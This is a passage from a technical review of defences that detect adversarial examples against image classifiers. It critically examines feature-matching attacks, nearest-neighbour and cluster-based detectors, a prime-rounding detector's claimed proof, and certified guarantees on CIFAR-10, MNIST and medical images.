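The robust classifier is a definite procedure, but it is unusable in practice because searching all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ is far too slow for a deep network. The theorem doesn't rule out that unlimited computation might make robust classification much easier. Tramèr doubts that it would, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more training data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 *training* images, which suggests that it lacks data rather than computing power. This part of the argument is a reasonable conjecture.

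Certified defences, which come with a proof that no attack within the budget succeeds, fit the theorem well. A certified classifier was robust for 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255, and a certified detector for 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. Tramèr warns against reading too much into the match, because extra computation could plausibly improve certified classifiers.

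The reduction gives reason to doubt a detector's claimed robustness only when the claimed distance is more than twice what good classifiers can withstand. In the two-class illustration, the detector at the input (−3, 0) is robust to any move of up to about 3.55, which implies a classifier robust to moves of up to about 1.78. The ordinary classifier already withstands any move of less than 3 from that input.

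### Where imitation is harder

Feature statistics are harder to imitate when a detector checks more layers. When Kaya and colleagues matched one layer, detectors in other layers still caught the attack. The structure of the network helps explain this. In the networks that Feather and colleagues tested, each stage computes its output from the one before, so a close match at an early stage produces a match at all later ones. Earlier stages can still differ when a late stage matches, and they generally did. Early stages also discard less information, and the images generated to match them, called metamers, closely resembled the original.

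This is consistent with the counting argument. Each extra score adds a gradient that the attacker has to avoid, so the angle $\varphi$ cannot increase and the change needed cannot decrease. Checking fifty scores instead of five would still leave more than 3,000 free directions, but they might be much less useful to the attacker. Kaya and colleagues' attack on all layers at once shows that an attacker can sometimes succeed despite the added difficulty.

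The difficulty depends on what the attacker tries to imitate. Yao and colleagues note that copying the features of one guide image in every layer is difficult for medical scans, because the backgrounds and diseased areas differ from one image to the next. Their own attack aims for the typical features of a class, which allows a much wider range of features.

Feature statistics are also easier to imitate when small changes to an image move the features a lot. Yao and colleagues use this to explain why their attack worked better on medical images than on CIFAR-10. In a stress test, they altered images to push the average activation of a layer as low or as high as possible. The features of retinal photographs and chest X-rays moved much further than those of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images.

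Successful attacks that change medical images by only one brightness level are hard to explain by shared predictive patterns alone, because Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks of that size on CIFAR-10 left such patterns almost unchanged. The images and networks were different, so the results don't contradict each other. But they suggest that an attacker can imitate feature statistics in more than one way, by adding patterns that really do predict the wrong class or by exploiting quirks of a single network. It is unknown how much each contributes to the successful attacks on detectors.

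## Can the detectors be made to withstand adaptive attacks?

An attacker who knows the detector has to change the network's predicted label while keeping the detector's statistic normal. Researchers have tried to make this harder by changing the statistic or the network that produces the features, and have also looked for a proof that every attack leaves a trace. Their results can overstate how well the detector works if the adaptive attack is weak, or if the network has become harder to fool for reasons unrelated to the detector.

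### Nearest neighbours on more robust features

Sitawarin and Wagner changed the features used to find nearest neighbours. They trained a network, froze its weights and replaced its last layer with a vote among the 75 training examples closest to the input in the third convolutional layer's features. This classifier never rejects an input, so their tests measure how hard the vote is to fool, not how many attacks it detects.

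They compared networks trained in different ways on MNIST. Some used no class labels. An autoencoder learned to reconstruct each image, and another network learned to tell how far an image had been rotated. The table gives the mean $L_2$ change an attack needed. A dash means there is no classifier to test without the neighbour vote.

| Features | Clean accuracy, network alone | Clean accuracy, neighbour vote | Change needed, network alone | Change needed, neighbour vote |
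|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 98.70% | 1.47 | 2.11 |
| Adversarially trained network | 94.70% | 97.26% | 2.91 | 3.04 |
| Autoencoder | – | 95.09% | – | 3.07 |
| Rotation network | – | 91.29% | – | 2.22 |
| Raw pixels | – | 94.57% | – | 3.14 |

Most of the second network's robustness comes from adversarial training. The neighbour vote added only 0.13 to the change needed, though it also raised clean accuracy by more than two points.

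Even that small gain is doubtful, because the networks alone were tested against the CW attack, and the neighbour vote against a version of the smooth-vote attack from 2019. Sitawarin and Wagner's stronger attack from 2020 fooled a neighbour vote on an adversarially trained network with a smaller change to the input than CW needed to fool the network alone. The neighbour vote's advantage disappeared under this stronger attack, although the networks in the two studies may differ.

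Raw pixels did slightly better than the autoencoder, which was trained without labels, at almost the same accuracy. The autoencoder may simply have preserved the distances between images. Sitawarin and Wagner pair the figure of 3.07 with an accuracy loss of 1.7 points compared with an earlier defence, but the autoencoder's loss was 3.9 points. The 1.7-point loss fits the adversarially trained network.

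They also found that one of their own results was misleading. One network, trained against $L_\infty$ attacks, seemed extremely robust to the gradient-based attack. But the boundary attack, which uses only the predicted labels and needs no gradient, succeeded on the first hundred test images with a mean change of about 2.0, far less than the gradient-based attack had needed. The network's gradients were probably masked, so they gave the gradient-based attack little useful guidance. The two attacks gave similar results on the other adversarially trained networks.

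### A separate cluster for adversarial examples

Joe and colleagues tried to remove the overlap they had found between clean and adversarial features. Their training method pulls the last-layer features of each class towards that class's Gaussian cluster and gives adversarial examples an additional cluster. If this also works on new attacks, a simple distance or likelihood can separate clean inputs from adversarial ones.

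Training a network to map adversarial examples to their own cluster resembles adding an output class for them, a defence that Carlini and Wagner bypassed in 2017. It works only if attacks made after training still fall in that cluster, and an attacker who knows the clusters can aim for a clean one instead.

Joe and colleagues did assume such an attacker, with full knowledge of the network and the detector. They measured the attack success ratio, the share of inputs for which some allowed change fools both the classifier $f$ and the detector $q$:

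$$\mathcal{S} = P\left(f(x) = y \text{ and, for some } \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\; f(x+\delta) \ne y \text{ and } q(x+\delta) \le 0\right)$$

The published formula applies $q$ to the clean image $x$, which must be a slip, since the attacker has to get the altered image past the detector. They ran seven attacks and limited the size of the changes in four norms. They report improving the worst-case ratio over existing detectors by up to 45% on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10.

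These tests are better than most because some of the attacks used only the network's outputs or a substitute network, so hidden gradients alone can't explain all the results. But the definition covers every allowed change, and an experiment tests only the changes its attacks find, so the measured ratio is a lower limit on the true one and could rise with a better attack. The ratio also doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that rejected every image would score zero, the best possible result.

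The method changes the classifier as well as the detector, so the classifier itself may have become harder to fool. Running the same attacks with the detector switched off would show how much of the improvement comes from the classifier.

### Smoother paths through the layers

Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy (2023), in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics*, also changed how the network is trained. They wanted clean inputs to move through the layers in similar ways, so that adversarial inputs would be easier to detect. They say this training doesn't necessarily make the network more robust.

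Their method suits residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the features it receives:

$$x_{m+1} = x_m + r_m(x_m)$$

For each correction $r_m$, the detector records its average squared value and the cosine of its angle with a vector of ones. A random forest then uses all these numbers to classify the input as clean or adversarial. A network with 50 blocks gives 100 numbers, which take little time to compute.

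During training, Karkar and colleagues look for a network that classifies the training data correctly while moving their features as little as possible. They minimise

$$\sum_{x}\sum_{m} \|r_m(x_m)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification loss, and increase $\lambda$ as training proceeds for as long as errors remain. They report that this improved clean accuracy and also helped other detectors that use hidden features.

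#### What the theory says about attacked inputs

Karkar and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much the corrections for two inputs can differ. For clean inputs, the bound depends on the distance between the inputs and on how well the trained network approximates an ideal solution. For other inputs, the bound also includes a term proportional to their distance from the region $X$ that clean data occupy.

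The theorem doesn't establish their conclusion that the paths of abnormal inputs differ more from those of clean ones. A looser upper bound allows a larger difference but doesn't require one, so an attacked input may still follow an ordinary path. The input's distance from $X$ also can't exceed the size of the perturbation, so the extra term is small for a small perturbation unless the term's constants are large.

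The proof also assumes that clean data fill a convex region with the full dimension of the input space. This is hard to reconcile with the off-manifold hypothesis, which holds that clean data lie on a thin, curved manifold.

#### How the detector fared

In the adaptive test, an attack let 25.7% of the adversarial examples that the Mahalanobis detector had caught escape detection, compared with 16.5% for Karkar and colleagues' own detector. If both detectors had initially caught 95% of adversarial examples, the Mahalanobis detector would still have caught about 71% after the attack, and theirs about 79%.

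The attack could probably have been stronger. Yao and colleagues' feature matching evaded the Mahalanobis detector completely on medical images, although it was much less effective on CIFAR-10. A random forest also has no useful gradient, so a gradient-based attack can fail even if the detector is not robust.

An attacker can avoid the forest by matching the norms and cosines, which do vary smoothly. This leaves the attacker a lot of freedom, because different corrections can have the same norm and cosine. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have an average square of 12.5 and a cosine of about 0.99. With hundreds of features per block, far more corrections match. The relevant test would be an attack that aims for the values typical of the wrong class in every block at once.

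### More layers or fewer features

Raghuram and colleagues' 2021 detector, JTLA, leaves the network unchanged and uses a different statistic. In each layer, it measures how unusual the class labels of the input's nearest neighbours would be for a clean input. It then combines the results from the layers into one test. JTLA needs no adversarial examples for training, so it can't overfit to one attack, as a logistic regression fitted to FGSM or CW examples can.

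To pass the test, an attacker has to keep the neighbours plausible across the layers. Raghuram and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on MNIST, but under the implausibly loose limit that Tramèr criticised, which lets the attacker substitute a genuine image of another digit. Such an image should usually pass any detector that accepts clean digits, so the attack must have missed easy solutions.

In Kaya and colleagues' independent test on CIFAR-10, JTLA was already so weak against ordinary PGD that the adaptive question hardly arises.

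A detector could also keep only the few features that react most strongly to attacks and combine them with unrelated tests, such as whether the prediction changes when the image is blurred. Selecting features this way makes the detector faster and removes those that add only noise. But the choice of features depends on the attacks used to select them, and an attacker who knows which features remain has fewer to imitate. The unrelated tests may constrain the attacker more than the selected features do.

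The way a test counts successes can make a combined detector of this kind look stronger than it is. On a test set that is half adversarial, an accuracy of 74% with a 10% false alarm rate means a detection rate of only 58%. A test may also count an attack as successful only if every image in a batch evades detection. If each image independently has a 90% chance of doing so, all the images in a batch of 64 will evade detection only about 0.1% of the time, so a very weak detector will appear to stop almost every attack.

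### A proposed proof of detection

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) aim for a mathematical guarantee. They describe each image in two ways and argue that an attack can't keep the two descriptions consistent.

One description is the usual feature vector, and the other is a copy of the image with every pixel value rounded to a prime number. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the method multiplies each value by $10^k$, drops the fraction and moves to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41.

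The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among clean images in both spaces and compares the two groups by the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. This distance doesn't need the groups to lie in the same space, because it compares only the distances within each group:

$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}\left(d_1(i,i') - d_2(j,j')\right)^2$$

Here $\pi$ matches the points of one group with those of the other, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the distances within the first and second groups. The result is zero if some matching preserves all distances. The detector computes this result for positions and for class labels, adds a direct comparison of the label distributions, and repeats all three with cluster centres in place of nearest neighbours. A support vector machine classifies the resulting six numbers.

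On CIFAR-10, Kaul and colleagues report an accuracy above 95% for 12 of 13 kinds of altered image, and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. The detector was not set up to handle an adaptive attacker in these tests, and some of the alterations, such as an 8° rotation or flipping five random pixels, are hardly attacks. Kaul and colleagues' detector learns to flag blurred and slightly rotated photographs, whereas Ma and colleagues trained theirs to accept harmless noise.

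The comparison with older detectors is also uneven. In the ImageNet tests, the Mahalanobis detector had 100% recall but 50% accuracy against all six attacks, so it must have flagged every clean image too. This suggests a badly chosen threshold or a fault in the set-up.

#### Does rounding to primes matter?

Kaul and colleagues expect rounding to absorb small perturbations, so that the rounded image stays the same while the features move. Their proposition that a pixel change smaller than the distance to the nearest prime has no effect isn't quite true as stated, because it ignores the dropped fraction. With $k = 2$, a value of 0.409 becomes 40, one unit from the prime 41, so adding 0.005 should have no effect. But the resulting 0.414 becomes 41, and the rounded value can jump from 0.37 to 0.41.

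A more serious problem is that typical attacks are too large for the rounding to remove. With $k = 4$, one brightness level corresponds to about 39 units, while the largest gap between primes below 10,000 is 36. Changing a pixel by a whole level therefore always changes its rounded value. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge that the rounding doesn't remove most attacks, and argue that the detector works whether or not it does.

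The reported results suggest that the primes contribute little. Mean detection accuracy stayed between about 95.4% and 95.7% for every $k$ from 3 to 8. With $k = 8$, the largest gap between consecutive primes is 220 units out of 100 million, so the rounded image is practically identical to the original. The detector is then comparing neighbours in feature space with neighbours among almost unaltered pixels, and this comparison seems to account for most of its accuracy.

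#### What the theorems guarantee

The central argument uses one bound for clean images and another for attacked ones. Let $U_1$ and $U_2$ be upper limits on the distance from a clean image to its $K$-th neighbour, in feature space and in the space of rounded images. With high probability,

$$\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{clean}} \le 4\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)(U_1 + U_2)^2$$

For an attacked image, suppose that its neighbours in feature space form a near group and a far group, with a gap of $\gamma$ between their distances from the image. Let $\theta$ be the share in the far group and $D$ the largest distance between any two of its neighbours among the rounded images. If $\gamma$ exceeds $D$, then

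$$\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{adv}} \ge 2\theta(1-\theta)(\gamma - D)^2$$

If the lower bound for attacked images exceeds the upper bound for clean ones, a threshold between the bounds separates the two kinds of image. The theorem doesn't prove that this happens. It defines the guaranteed gap as the difference between the bounds, or zero if they overlap.

The condition is demanding. The detector uses $K = 8$, and $\theta = 1/2$ gives the highest lower bound. Separation then requires

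$$\gamma > D + \sqrt{7}\,(U_1 + U_2)$$

The distance to the far neighbours must therefore be more than 2.6 times the sum of the two clean limits. An attack that moves the features far from all clean data can meet this condition. The guarantee doesn't cover feature matching, in which the attacker copies the features of a clean image from the wrong class, because the altered image then has that image's neighbours, at ordinary distances.

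Kaul and colleagues also claim that the guaranteed gap grows with the square of the perturbation. Their derivation points the other way. To estimate $\gamma$, they start from the gap $\Delta$ between near and far neighbours of the clean image and subtract twice the greatest possible effect of the attack:

$$\gamma \ge \Delta - 2(\text{movement of the features} + 1)$$

The 1 is for the changed label. If $\Delta = 5$, $D = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1/2$, a movement of 0.5 gives a lower bound of 1.125 on $\mathrm{GW}^2_{\text{adv}}$, a movement of 1 gives 0.125, and a movement of 2 gives zero. Larger attacks weaken the bound. The underlying assumption limits how far features move on average, but it sets no minimum movement, and a proof of detection would need one.

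This step also keeps the same neighbours before and after the attack. A successful attack usually brings in neighbours from another class, and the detector relies on that change.

Experimental evidence also counts against the guarantee. The theorems cover only the nearest neighbours, not the cluster centres. If they guaranteed a useful gap in practice, the nearest-neighbour scores alone should separate the images almost perfectly. With only those scores, accuracy was 67.7% against AutoAttack, 76.2% against CW and 62.5% against PGD. The high figures depend on also using the cluster centres.

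#### An attacker without the secret bits

The adaptive attacker in Kaul and colleagues' test knows the network and the method but not the secret bits $b$, and averages over guesses. The attack maximises

$$\ell(f(x'), y) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_b\left[D(\phi(x'), \phi(x)) + D(\phi_b(x'), \phi_b(x))\right]$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss for the correct label, $\phi$ gives the ordinary features, $\phi_b$ gives features of the rounded image, and $D$ here measures the difference between two sets of features. A second version doubles the weight on the ordinary features. Detection remained between 84% and 90% on CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images.

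The penalty works against the attack. If the attacker wants the network to call a cat a dog, the penalty favours features close to those of the original cat, whereas successful feature matching moves them towards those of ordinary dogs. A stronger attack would aim for the wrong class and lower the detector's six scores directly, updating the neighbours as the image changes.

Not knowing the secret bits may hinder the attacker only slightly. For $k$ of 4 or more, the bits change each pixel by less than one brightness level, so the attacker could probably use the unrounded image as a substitute.

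### A guarantee that covers an informed attacker

Sitawarin and Wagner offer a more modest guarantee for a classifier that uses the single nearest neighbour. They build the network so that its features can never move by more than a known multiple $L$ of the change in the image. Let $a$ be the distance in feature space to the nearest training example of the predicted class, and $b$ the distance to the nearest one of any other class. An attack can increase $a$ and decrease $b$ by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$ each, so the label can't change while

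$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{b - a}{2L}$$

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the network, the training examples and the method, because the inequality covers every change of that size. On MNIST, the average guaranteed distance was 0.86. The method guaranteed the label against changes of up to 0.5 for 80% of test images, and up to 1 for 36%. These distances are much smaller than the 3.04 that an attack needed against the neighbour vote on adversarially trained features, but a better attack can't reduce them. The guarantee comes from limiting how far the features can move, and it requires no detector.
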